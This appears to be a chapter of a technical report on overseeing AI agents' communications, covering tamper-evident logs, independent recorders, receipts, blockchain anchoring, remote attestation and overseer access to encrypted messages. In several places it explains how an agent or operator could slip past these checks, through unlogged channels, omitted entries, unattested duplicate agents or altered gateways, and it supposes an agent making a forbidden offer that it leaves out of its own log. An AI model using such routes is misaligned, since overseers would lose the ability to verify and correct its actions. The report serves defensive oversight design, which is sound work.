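### Unaltered, complete and true

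When a company presents its log, there are three separate claims to check: that nobody has altered the entries, that none are missing, and that they are true. Hashes, trees and witnesses support the first claim very well, but if the company advertises a "tamper-proof log", its customers may think it has established all three.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's log is signed and chained, and passes verification. The log lists three emails with attachments sent to outside addresses, but a separate log kept by the company's mail gateway lists four. The signed log cannot show whether the agent sent the fourth email by a route that bypasses the log (a failure of coverage), the log dropped the entry (a failure of completeness), or a person used the same account.

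Zhao then proves that no log written only by the party under audit can show that every message followed the rules. In the pump example, the buyer's agent could make two authorised offers and log both, or it could make the same two offers plus a forbidden third and log only the authorised ones. The log would be identical in both cases, and so would its hashes, signatures and witnessed roots. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. Either "compliant" or "non-compliant" would be wrong in one of them, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Stronger cryptography would not change this, because the forbidden offer was never logged.

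A second log kept by an independent writer can reveal omissions and fabrications in the first. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai, Yang and colleagues inserted 28 of these into the log that an agent's surrounding software kept of its own activity. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

Catching a violation is easier than proving there were none. An auditor with a complete list of approvals can disprove the claim that a person approved every message by finding one genuine message with no approval on the list. To support the claim, the auditor needs a second record that every message had to pass through.

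Even a complete, unaltered log can contain false entries. In another part of Zhao's case, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email to a press address, but the server that issues approvals had no record of one. The entry proves only that the chat window registered a confirmation under that user's account. Similarly, an entry reading "manager approved $40" would not prove that the manager approved it if the buyer's agent wrote the entry.

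Current rules don't specify which records a company needs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao points out that it does not identify the records that would settle a given claim. Its duties take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A September 2026 IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires tamper-evident audit records, but according to Zhao, its minimum fields include the action requested and not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that the buyer's agent sent an offer without showing to whom or at what price.

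### Numbering messages so that omissions leave gaps

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that the agents under suspicion are the ones writing the record. It proposes placing recorders outside the agents' control at five points: when an agent calls its model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. It calls these recorders witnesses, though they capture events rather than compare versions of a log. They keep their signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a processor area shielded from the rest of the machine.

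Each recorder numbers the messages on each channel in order, chains them with hashes and continuously publishes the roots to a transparency log, the public append-only record described above. Suppose the channel from the buyer's agent to the supplier's agent has entries 41, 42 and 43, and an employee deletes 42. The missing number shows that an entry is gone, but nobody can tell what it contained. The employee can't close the gap by renumbering 43, because the published root already commits to the old number. The system can raise an alarm as soon as the next entry arrives, so a missing last message goes unnoticed until another message follows.

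This protects against someone who deletes entries after a recorder has numbered them, but a dishonest recorder could let a message through without numbering it, which would leave no gap. Sardianos and colleagues accept that one organisation cannot solve this alone, so they propose that each organisation run its own recorders. If the supplier's recorder lists a third offer that the buyer's recorder lacks, an investigator knows that at least one of the records is wrong. If both recorders are dishonest and omit the offer, the records agree and neither shows that it was made. Sardianos and colleagues therefore allow an investigator to name a responsible party only when recorders in separate organisations and a test of what caused the harm both support the finding.

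The guarantee also applies only to channels that have a recorder. An agent that acts through any other channel leaves no gap in the numbering, and Sardianos and colleagues treat those channels as a remaining assumption. They want the operator, before the agents start work, to publish a signed list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it doesn't. An investigator could then tell evidence that has gone missing from evidence the operator never planned to collect.

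The HANSARD paper calls its proposal "an architecture, not a system". It has not been built, and the paper leaves open whether recording at all five points would be affordable at normal traffic volumes. The numbering is simple enough that it would very likely work. Making sure that the five points catch everything is much harder, and nobody has tested whether they would.

### Receipts from the receiver

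Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, goes further than placing a recorder beside the agent and moves the record to the other side of the conversation. In his protocol, Sello, the service that receives a message signs a receipt for it:

1. The buyer's agent sends its offer along with an authorisation token. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and the issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
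2. The supplier's service handles the offer and writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and hashes of the offer and the reply.
3. The service encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log with witnesses.
4. The owner later searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

The buyer's agent cannot forge or edit these receipts, even if an attacker controls both the agent and the computers it runs on, because it never holds the supplier's signing key. The receipts also add little overhead. Each takes up 467 bytes, and in Figuera's measurements the service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check it, not counting the time spent communicating with the log.

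A receipt is still only the supplier's claim, so the supplier could issue one for a $44 offer that the buyer's agent never made. Combining the receipt with the buyer's signature on the offer would be sensible, because a false price would have no matching signature and the buyer could not deny an offer it had signed.

This combination also fails if the sender and receiver collude. They can sign matching papers for $40 and settle at $44, or exchange an offer and issue no receipt. Figuera assumes that at least one service the agent deals with is honest, and hopes its records will expose the others. A real delivery of 500 pumps would normally produce receipts from a freight company and a bank, so an order without them would look suspicious. He describes this as an additional defence rather than a cryptographic guarantee. It works better against invented transactions than hidden ones, because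 an agent that contacts no participating service produces no receipts to compare.

Receipts can also go missing between the log and the owner. If the log contains twenty matching receipts and the keeper returns only ten, all ten pass every check. To guard against this, the owner can download the whole log and search it, or require services to publish in several logs. All of this would require services to issue receipts. Figuera reports that none do and that they have little reason to start.

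### Anchoring a record on a blockchain

Two companies in a dispute may not agree on whose log to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a record that many independent computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it. Their recorder collects messages into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and writes the tree's 32-byte root to the blockchain. Each root also depends on the previous batch. The messages stay with the company. In their test, the recorder detected all ten split histories because each false version's root differed from the one on the blockchain.

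Until the next anchor, someone who takes over the machine can still rewrite the newest entries. Smaller batches shorten this window but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and projected these costs for 100,000 messages, assuming one message per second and particular fee levels:

| Messages per anchor | Longest time without an anchor | Cost on Ethereum's main blockchain | Cost on a cheaper network built on top of it |
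|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Most companies could afford the prices in the last column, but many would not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties that can agree on one in advance. A blockchain is mainly useful for parties that cannot agree. If a company loses the messages, the blockchain cannot restore them, and the anchor proves only that a record once existed.

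An anchor shows that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not who wrote it or whether it is accurate. Brömme warns that a compromised recorder could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. If the buyer's agent offered $44 and the recorder stored $40, the blockchain would preserve the wrong price indefinitely. Two colluding companies could also anchor a false contract, and it would pass every later check. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise do not trust anything written after an attacker has taken over the machine, and they say their design does not attempt completeness.

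Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest reducing the risk of a dishonest recorder by running the gateway that handles an agent's tool calls in a trusted execution environment. The hardware could sign a statement of which software is running there. An auditor could then compare that software with a published version that records every call, without relying on the operator's word. They have not built this, and they note that a stolen hardware key or a route around the gateway would still defeat it.

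## Proving what software an agent is running

The buyer's company could use a trusted execution environment to run the gateway that logs its agent's messages, as Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest. The supplier and the auditor would still need to know which program is running there. An employee could install a version of the gateway software that omits every offer above $50,000 from the log. If that version can use the old signing key, the log still passes every check, because the signatures show only that someone held the key, not that an unmodified logger and filter handled the messages.

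Remote attestation can provide evidence of which software an agent is running, through a statement signed by the hardware it runs on. If the statement also shows that only the approved gateway can use the key that signs messages, a valid signature on a message means that the gateway handled it.

The trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, shields the gateway's memory even from the operating system and anything an administrator runs on it. An enclave can contain a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm each have a version.

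### One attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the IETF, is the standard account of the roles and messages in remote attestation. The attester is the machine that has to prove its state, here the buyer's gateway. The verifier, which the auditor runs in this example, judges the proof. The relying party, here the supplier's agent, acts on the verifier's judgement.

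1. When the gateway's machine starts, code in read-only memory computes the hash of the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, which in turn hashes the gateway program. Each layer measures the next before starting it, and no layer can alter the measurement of itself.
2. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
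3. An isolated part of the machine signs the measurements and the nonce with an attestation key. The result is called evidence. The gateway program has no access to this key, so it cannot forge evidence about itself.
4. The verifier checks the signature, using a statement in which the chip's manufacturer vouches for the key, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.
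5. The verifier signs a result, and the supplier's agent decides by its own rules whether that result is good enough to accept the offer.

The employee's altered gateway has a different hash, so it fails at step 4. However, anyone who can edit the list of reference values can get altered software approved. The manufacturer's statement also covers every genuine chip the manufacturer has made, so a verifier that must accept only the buyer's gateway needs a list of particular machines.

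The result can reach the supplier in two ways. In the passport model, the gateway gets the result from the verifier and shows it to the supplier, and can show the same result to others. In the background-check model, the gateway gives its evidence to the supplier, who forwards it to the verifier, so the verifier learns who is contacting whom, and when. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a privacy problem, though an overseer might welcome the information.

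The nonce proves that the machine signed the evidence after the challenge, but the measurements may be much older. If the machine measured the gateway at 8 a.m. and answers a challenge at noon, it signs a four-hour-old hash. If an attacker exploited a bug at 10 a.m. to change the running program, that hash would not reflect the change.

### Tying the evidence to the connection

The supplier also has to know that the evidence describes the machine at the other end of its TLS connection. Otherwise, a machine running altered software could pass off an approved machine's evidence as its own. Mihalcea and colleagues consider a link between the evidence and the connection essential for every use they list, and cite a high-severity vulnerability from 2026 as an example of what can happen without it.

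Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, derive the link from the connection's own secrets. TLS includes a function, the exporter, that computes further values from the keys both ends share. The supplier's server sends a request containing a fresh value *r*. Both sides then compute

*e* = Exporter(connection secrets, fixed label, *r*)
*b* = H(gateway's public key, *e*)

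The gateway's hardware includes *b* in the evidence it signs, and the supplier compares that *b* with the value it computed itself. Any other connection has different secrets and therefore a different *b*, so evidence made for another connection fails the comparison.

The evidence must also contain a hash of the public key that the gateway uses to identify itself on the connection. The supplier checks this hash against the gateway's certificate. Without this check, the company could keep the private key outside the enclave, where ordinary software could use it, without the supplier noticing.

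Even with both checks, the cryptography guarantees only that the enclave knows the key, as Sardar and colleagues acknowledge. The platform has to ensure the rest. The enclave must have generated the key and must never release it. For confidential computing, the TLS software must run inside the enclave without leaking secrets, and the measurements must cover that software. Unsigned code must not be able to request evidence. An auditor has to verify these conditions by other means, such as inspecting the source code.

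The link also makes attestation less convenient. TLS normally lets two parties resume an earlier connection with a shorter handshake. Sardar and colleagues forbid this because a resumed connection has new secrets, so *b* no longer matches. In their version of the passport model, the verifier's result must also contain *b*, so the gateway can't reuse the result for another connection. A buyer's agent that asks 50 suppliers for a price would need 50 separate results.

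### The state of the IETF's work

The proposal by Sardar and colleagues is a candidate for a standard that an IETF working group called SEAT is preparing. The charter in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* limits the standard to version 1.3 of TLS and its variant for datagrams. It allows extensions but no changes to the existing messages or to the way TLS derives its keys. The group also plans to have researchers analyse the protocol formally while it writes the specification. In November 2026 the proposal was in its sixth version but still an individual draft, not a working group document.

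*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Reddy, 2026) presents a competing design that attests during the handshake instead of after it. Reddy also co-authored the other proposal.

Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, argues for attesting after the TLS handshake. He reports that the prominent implementations that attest during the handshake all accept evidence relayed from another machine, and that fixing this for confidential computing would require changes to TLS that the charter rules out. Attestation after the handshake can also be repeated later on the same connection. Sardar is the lead author of the proposal he favours, so his comparison is not neutral. But he points out that Google and Microsoft already attest after the handshake, which is some evidence that the approach works in practice.

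### What a matching hash leaves open

Even if the supplier's agent can verify that it is talking to a genuine chip running version 2.3 of the approved gateway, that version may have a bug. If the bug drops every thousandth log entry, every copy will do so and still have the correct hash. A developer can publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same hash. Outsiders can then look for the bug, and they are most likely to find it if the program is small enough to test completely, which was Anderson's third condition for a reference monitor.

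A machine can also hash a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The auditor could then check that the company hasn't replaced the model it submitted for testing. But Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so verifying what an agent is does not guarantee what it will do. An agent that passed a thousand test negotiations could still make a forbidden offer in the next one.

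Weights are also easy to copy, and Otsuka and colleagues note that a company can run many instances of the same model at once. The buyer's company could use an attested agent with this supplier and run a second, unattested one on another server. The first agent's evidence would not reveal the second. The supplier can refuse to deal with unattested agents, but they can still deal with companies that don't ask for evidence.

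An agent's behaviour also depends on text it receives after start-up, including its instructions, its memory of earlier tasks and the supplier's replies. Sardar counts such context among the things a machine can't include in evidence produced before or during the handshake. Hashing the text later would solve only part of the problem, because the verifier would have no approved hash to compare with that of an email that arrived two minutes ago. The hash would help an auditor check later whether the company had rewritten the email in its records, but not whether the email contained a prompt injection.

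Agents that learn while they work raise a further difficulty. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, observe that an identity based on a hash of the weights does not survive the first update. They leave weights, memory and skills out of the hash and freeze only the agent's mandate, its prohibitions and the upper limit of its authority. A gate then works out the effect of each action the agent proposes, such as writing to a file or reading a secret, and refuses any action that exceeds the limit. Qin and colleagues prove that over *n* checks, the probability that the agent ever exceeds its authority is at most

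δ_A(*n*) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The three terms are, in order, the probabilities that the gate underestimates an effect, that something bypasses or subverts the gate, and that someone substitutes a different policy with the same hash. The bound doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so the upper limit on the probability of exceeding its authority is the same for a badly mistaken agent as for a good one.

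A good hash function makes the third term negligible, so the result depends mostly on the other two. Qin and colleagues tested the gate against 32 attacks. A gate that relied on names and stated intentions let through 75% of them, while one that followed each action as it ran let through none. That is encouraging, but 32 attacks is a small sample, and they say that reliably judging the effects of arbitrary commands and scripts remains an unsolved problem.

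Their design suggests a practical way to divide oversight. The logger and the gate are good candidates for attestation because they change rarely and have reference values, while the overseer treats the agent as an unknown. The frozen hash alone would not convince a remote auditor, since a dishonest operator's computer can report any hash. The auditor would need attestation to confirm that the real gate was using the policy with that hash. Even then, a gate that checks only effects such as "sends a message to the supplier" could not interpret the offer itself.

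### Attesting again during the work

Two agents may keep a connection open for days, during which the buyer's company could give its agent new tools or wider permissions. Evidence from the start of the connection would not show these changes. *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025) therefore calls for attestation during the session that covers the platform, a manifest of the agent's models, tools and policies, and a cryptographic commitment to its runtime context.

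Mihalcea and colleagues describe a similar use, in which one side requests new evidence just before a payment or another high-impact action. The supplier could do this before accepting the $20,000 pump order. If the evidence covered the agent's permissions, the supplier would see that the buyer's company had raised the agent's spending limit since the morning. Mihalcea and colleagues also mention a proposal in which a governance body, rather than the trading partner, checks the evidence to prevent harmful actions.

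Repeated attestation shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed, but doesn't eliminate it. If the supplier requests evidence every ten minutes, a change that lasts only five may never appear in it. Ideally, the supplier could verify that every change between requests had followed an agreed policy, but Mihalcea and colleagues know of no current system that guarantees this.

More frequent checks also take more time. Sardar quotes preliminary measurements by Markus Rudy, who tested attested TLS in Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems. Setting up the connection and delivering the evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD processors and 1,020 milliseconds on Intel processors, where verification added another 340. These figures come from one laboratory, where both ends of the connection ran on the same machine, and Rudy could not explain why the Intel processors were so slow.

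Syros and colleagues timed a calendar task in which the model took 50 seconds. At the Intel speed, one attestation would add about 1.4 seconds to that task. Attesting before each of ten messages would add almost 14 seconds, more than a quarter of the model's time. That delay would be tolerable for a purchase order, but probably not for agents that exchange hundreds of short messages.

### Models on AI chips

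Rudy's figures cover attestation on ordinary server processors. Large models usually run on separate AI chips, outside the processor's protected memory. To protect the model, the company needs an AI chip with its own confidential mode, which Nvidia offers in its recent data-centre chips. The AI chip produces its own evidence, and the verifier has to check both the processor and the AI chip. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, in which one component collects evidence from the others and passes it on.

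The processor and the AI chip also have to encrypt the data they exchange, which slows the transfer. The relative slowdown should therefore be smaller for a model that computes for several seconds on a short prompt than for a job that constantly moves large amounts of data.

Overseeing messages may not require evidence from the AI chip, because a gateway that logs offers, verifies signatures and enforces a spending limit can run entirely on an ordinary processor. The overseer needs that evidence only when it wants to know which model the agent is using, or when the filter itself contains a language model.

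### When the machine belongs to the party under oversight

Everything so far assumes that the attestation key stays inside the hardware. Someone who extracted the key could sign evidence for software that was not running, and the verifier would accept it. Birkholz and colleagues warn of the same risk at the factory, where the manufacturer installs the key or records its public half, so an overseer has to trust the manufacturer as well as the chip.

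Published physical attacks have defeated the enclaves in current server processors. Intel and AMD design these enclaves mainly to withstand hostile software, including the cloud provider's own, and their stated threat models exclude many physical attacks. Sardar cites attacks on enclaves as a reason to doubt that the technology is mature enough to build into the TLS handshake.

This threat model is often reasonable for the customers these products were designed for. A hospital that rents a server wants to protect patient data from the cloud provider's software and from other customers. The server is in a guarded building, and the provider would risk its business by attacking its own machines.

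Oversight can reverse these roles. The buyer's company may own the server that runs the gateway, have a motive to falsify the log, and be able to open the machine in private. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may trust machines on its own premises but not those that others own. An auditor who relies on an enclave in the buyer's server room depends on protection that the chip makers do not promise.

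The companies could put the gateway in a data centre run by someone both they and the auditor trust, and have the verifier accept only the machines there. This would bring the enclave back within its intended threat model, but it would add another party to trust. An overseer could also require evidence from several vendors' chips, or use proofs that need no trusted hardware. If the auditor's main worry is an employee who edits the log from a desk, an enclave in the company's own building may be enough, as long as the employee can't get into the server room.

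## Encrypting messages while letting an overseer read them

A gateway can log the buyer's offers or enforce a spending limit only if it can read them, but companies have good reasons to encrypt agents' messages. The $40 price in the pump offer is a trade secret, because a competitor who learned it could undercut the supplier. A clinic's agent sends patients' test results, and many agents attach passwords or access tokens to their tool calls. Encryption protects this information from eavesdroppers, but it also keeps out the overseer unless the designers build in a way for it to read the messages.

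There are four main ways to encrypt messages while letting an overseer read them. They differ in who can read the offer, whom the two companies have to trust, and how much a thief gains from one stolen key.

### Decryption at a gateway

Many companies already decrypt their employees' web traffic at a gateway on the edge of the company network, and they can do the same with their agents' traffic. The buyer's company sets up its own certificate authority and adds it to the list of authorities its agents trust. When the buyer's agent tries to connect to the supplier, the gateway answers in the supplier's place, using a certificate that the company's authority has just issued for the supplier's domain. The gateway then opens a second TLS connection to the real supplier. It decrypts the agent's offer from the first connection, reads it, and either blocks it or re-encrypts it and sends it over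 the second.

The gateway's administrators can read everything that passes through it. The agent also has to rely on the gateway to check the supplier's real certificate, which the agent never sees. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric et al., 2017) found that many interception products did such checks badly and left connections less secure than before.

The most dangerous key to lose is the private key of the company's certificate authority. A thief who had it and could intercept traffic from the company's agents could pose to them as any website. The thief still couldn't read traffic recorded before the theft, because each connection has its own keys.

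Interception also conflicts with some of the protections described earlier. In SAGA both agents present certificates, so an intercepting gateway would need the private key of the buyer's agent. The gateway would also split the channel into two connections with different secrets, so attestation evidence tied to one would fail on the other. Making the gateway an open participant is cleaner, so that the agent gives it the offer and the supplier knows it is dealing with the buyer's gateway. The buyer's signature on the offer remains valid either way, because it covers the message rather than the connection.

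### An extra key for the overseer

Encryption can also have more than one recipient. The buyer's agent picks a random message key *k*, encrypts the offer *m* with it once, and then encrypts *k* twice:

*c* = E(*k*, *m*)
*w*₁ = Encrypt(supplier's public key, *k*)
*w*₂ = Encrypt(overseer's public key, *k*)

It sends all three values. The supplier recovers *k* from *w*₁, and the overseer recovers it from *w*₂. The extra recipient adds about 80 bytes with the usual methods, or roughly 1,100 with a quantum-resistant one.

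No gateway has to see the plain text, but the overseer has to rely on the sending agent to put the right key into *w*₂. The encryption doesn't enforce this, and neither the supplier nor a gateway can check it by looking at *w*₂. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the key is right without opening the message. The overseer also reads the offer only after the agent has sent it, unless delivery waits for approval.

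A stolen overseer key is much worse than a stolen gateway key. It decrypts every message ever encrypted to it, including those the thief recorded years earlier.

Supporting an extra recipient also gives programmers another chance to make mistakes. From 1997, business versions of the encryption program PGP could encrypt each message to the employer's key as well as the recipient's. In 2000 the researcher Ralf Senderek found that some versions accepted an extra key that a stranger had attached to someone's public key, and then encrypted messages for that person so that the stranger could read them too.

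### Key escrow split among several holders

In key escrow, a third party holds a key that can decrypt other people's messages. Suppose the supplier's agent decrypts offers with a long-term private key and an escrow agent keeps a copy. The sender can't leave the overseer out, because the escrow agent can read any offer the supplier can read. But the escrow agent could then read everything alone, so designers split the copy.

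In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret key among several holders so that a chosen number of them can recover it together. For example, if the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it, we pick a random slope, say 3, and compute 7 + 3*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three shares are 10, 2 and 5. The first two holders can subtract 10 from 2 to get −8, then add 11 to get the slope, 3. Subtracting the slope from the first share, 10, gives the key, 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because for each possible key from 0 to 10 there is a slope that produces the same share. Real keys need much larger numbers but the same arithmetic.

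If an auditor, a court and a trade association each have one share, a thief has to break into two of them. The companies have to trust that no two holders will collude, and the overseer has to rely on two of them responding when needed. If two holders put the key together to open a single disputed offer, whoever assembles it can then open all the others. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder perform part of the calculation for one message, so the full key never exists in one place.

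Splitting the decryption key among several holders makes escrow slow by design. This suits a later investigation, but not a decision on whether to let an offer through now. The holders should never receive an agent's signing key, because they could use it to forge the agent's offers.

### Inspection on the device before encryption

The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, has the offer in plain text before it opens a TLS connection. An inspection program on the same machine can read the offer then, check it against a list of rules, and block or report it. The encrypted connection to the supplier stays intact, and no outsider holds a key to it.

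Users must instead trust whoever writes the rules and receives the reports. Although there is no decryption key to steal, someone who stole the key that signs updates to the inspector could install a version that copies every message to an outsider, on every machine that accepts the update. A remote overseer also needs to know that the machine's owner hasn't switched the inspector off. Attestation would be a good way to check this.

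| Arrangement | Who can read the offer, besides the two agents | Who must be trusted | What one stolen key exposes | Can it block the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The gateway's administrators | The gateway's operator | Future connections that the thief can intercept | Yes |
| Extra key | The overseer | The overseer, and the sender to include the right key | All messages encrypted to that key, past and future | Only if delivery waits |
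| Escrow, two of three | Any two holders together | The holders not to collude | One share: nothing. Two: all messages to that recipient | No |
| Device inspection | Whoever receives the inspector's reports | The author of the rules and the machine's owner | With the update key, whatever the machines handle from then on | Yes |

For a company watching its own agents, an open gateway or an inspector seems best in theory, because both can block messages and neither leaves behind a key that could decrypt old traffic.

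### Forward secrecy and stored access

Forward secrecy keeps old messages secret even if a long-term key later leaks, because both sides delete the secret numbers they used to compute each connection's key. Someone who steals the supplier's long-term key on Friday can pose as the supplier from then on, but can't decrypt Monday's offer.

An overseer who wants to read a message a year later must keep either its text or a key to it, and a thief can steal whatever is kept. Suppose agents send 1,000 messages a day and encrypt each message key to one overseer key. After three years, that key opens about 1.1 million messages. If the overseer changes keys every month, one stolen key opens only about 30,000. The overseer can also destroy each private key once nobody needs the records, say after three years. This restores forward secrecy for those messages, but only after the three-year delay, and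 a thief who breaks into the key store before then can steal 36 monthly keys.

Banks raised this conflict while the IETF was writing TLS 1.3. Older versions allowed a method that let a server's long-term key decrypt recorded traffic, and some banks used it to monitor their own data centres. In 2016 an industry group asked the IETF to keep the method. The IETF dropped it, and in 2018 the European standards body ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3 in which the server reuses one Diffie–Hellman secret and shares it with the monitoring equipment. This allows monitoring, but the traffic lacks forward secrecy for as long as that secret exists.

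### The Clipper chip

The US government tried split escrow on a national scale with the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between NIST and a branch of the Treasury. With every call, the chip sent an extra field containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with legal authorisation could obtain both parts of the chip's key, combine them, decrypt the field and listen to the call.

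Critics quickly raised several objections. Both escrow holders belonged to the executive branch of the same government, so splitting the key protected callers from a rogue clerk but did little to protect them from the government itself. Outsiders couldn't freely examine the encryption method because it was secret. Foreign customers didn't want to buy telephones that the US government could tap. And the chip was voluntary, while anyone could already download PGP, so the people the police most wanted to hear had the least reason to use it.

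In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a modified device could use the Clipper chip's encryption while making the field meant to give investigators access useless. Few customers other than the government bought AT&T's Clipper telephone device, and by 1996 officials had moved on to other escrow plans. The mathematics of the key split held up, but the scheme failed on coverage, for reasons that would also apply to a voluntary escrow scheme for agents.

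### *Keys Under Doormats*

Twenty years later, police chiefs in the United States and Britain were again asking for guaranteed access to encrypted messages. Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and thirteen other specialists replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson and colleagues, 2015). They argued that such access would make everyone's communication less secure, not that it was impossible to build.

Giving an overseer the keys to read messages would undo good security practice, because systems would have to give up forward secrecy or store keys that they now delete. Modern encryption also tends to use one shared key both to hide a message and to show that nobody altered it, so anyone given the key to read messages could also forge them.

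Access also makes systems more complicated, which creates more security holes. In 2004 and 2005, intruders turned on the wiretapping function built into Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

Their third worry is that storing the keys to everyone's messages in one place would attract the best-equipped attackers in the world. Governments have a poor record of guarding sensitive data. Weeks before the paper appeared, the US government had admitted that attackers had stolen the personnel records of millions of its employees.

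If a product sold in fifty countries has to give the police in one of them access to messages, the other forty-nine governments will ask for the same. If, for illustration, ten governments each held a key and each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing it, the chance that at least one would lose its key in a given year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%.

How much of this applies to agents depends on who the overseer is. A company that reads its own agents' messages holds its own key, answers to itself and mostly bears the damage if it fails. The objections about concentration and jurisdiction therefore hardly apply to it, though the one about complexity still does. All these objections would apply to a single protocol for all agents with a public overseer, probably more strongly than they do to telephones, because a stolen agent message may contain a password that still works. Kasselman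 and colleagues recommend keeping credentials away from the model itself, and keeping them out of messages too would remove part of that risk.

### Critics of scanning on devices

Inspecting messages before they are encrypted seems to avoid the problem of stored keys. Apple proposed a version of this in August 2021. Before uploading photos to Apple's cloud, an iPhone would compare their digital fingerprints with those of known child abuse images, and after about thirty matches Apple's staff would review the matching photos. Apple postponed the plan about a month later and abandoned it in December 2022.

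*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson and colleagues, 2021), which shares many authors with *Keys Under Doormats*, argues against scanning messages on users' phones. A scanner on every phone searches everyone, not just suspects as a wiretap does. It looks for whatever is on a list, so a government that wants to search for political leaflets only has to get the list changed. Users can't check this, because the list has to stay secret. Criminals can study a scanner that runs on their own phones, and may learn to avoid it or to trigger false alarms about other people. Attackers can also try to take over the scanner, which has access to private data.

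These arguments are strong for telephones but weaker for a server that runs purchasing agents, because the company installs the inspector, knows the rules and can publish them to its staff. The last problem still applies most strongly, since an inspector on a server that handles all of a company's contracts is an attractive target for attackers.

### Do agents need privacy?

Most of this criticism rests on people's right to talk in private. Under current law, an AI agent has no such right, and nobody is wronged when a company reads what its inventory program wrote to its freight program. Firms already inspect their own traffic for viruses and leaks. One reply is therefore that the encryption debate has little to do with agents.

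Inside one company, I find no good reason to hide agents' messages from an overseer. The instruction to the subagent about freight prices seems a clear example. Reading messages is harder to justify when the agent speaks for a person. If someone tells an assistant to ask a doctor about a rash, the message belongs to the patient even though the assistant wrote it, so the overseer would be reading a patient's message to a doctor.

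Agents' messages may include the words of people who don't use an agent. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* describes a person who writes to a friend in an encrypted messaging app. The friend's AI assistant has access to the app, so it can read the decrypted message and pass it to the AI company, and the sender has no way of knowing. Users don't always choose to give an assistant this access, either. According to CircleID, in July 2025 Google let its Gemini assistant use WhatsApp by default on Android phones, and many users first learned of the change from an email.

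If a universal protocol made all agents' messages readable to an overseer, the overseer could also read private chats whenever one participant had an assistant switched on, without anyone breaking the messaging app's encryption. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, warned in October 2026 that independent app developers were losing the ability to offer privacy at all. She was talking about assistants built into operating systems, not about oversight, but an overseer with a right to those assistants' traffic would get access to everything they see.

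Messages between companies raise a different problem. When the buyer's gateway reads the supplier's reply, it may see a price the supplier offers to no one else. The buyer has to know that price, but problems arise if the buyer's auditor also works for a rival pump maker, or if a public authority in the buyer's country can read a foreign supplier's terms. The supplier never agreed to the buyer's choice of overseer and can't check how that overseer guards its keys. A contract between the two companies can settle this for one trading relationship, but a company with thousands of partners in dozens of countries would face the jurisdiction problem of 2015 again.

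### The Codex case

Until June 2026, the company that runs the agents could always read their messages. That month, this stopped being true for many users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software.

Codex runs on the developer's machine, while its models run on OpenAI's servers. A main agent can split up a job and give parts of it to subagents. Vaughan (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, describes what has happened to those instructions since a change that OpenAI merged on 5 June:

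1. The main agent's model writes an instruction, such as "update the tests".
2. OpenAI's service encrypts it and returns only the ciphertext to Codex.
3. Codex saves the ciphertext in the session history, leaves the field for readable text empty, and forwards the ciphertext to the subagent.
4. OpenAI's servers decrypt it when the subagent's model processes its input.

The developer can see when the main agent started a subagent and what the subagent produced. But if the subagent breaks the test suite, the developer can't tell whether it misunderstood a sensible instruction or followed a bad one.

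At first the effect depended on the model and the settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that users of GPT-5.5 couldn't turn the encryption off for a time, though OpenAI apparently moved that model back to readable instructions. A version of Codex released on 14 July then made the new system compulsory for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, while the smallest, Luna, kept the readable one. Several developers also complained that the handover sometimes failed because the subagent's side couldn't decrypt the instruction.

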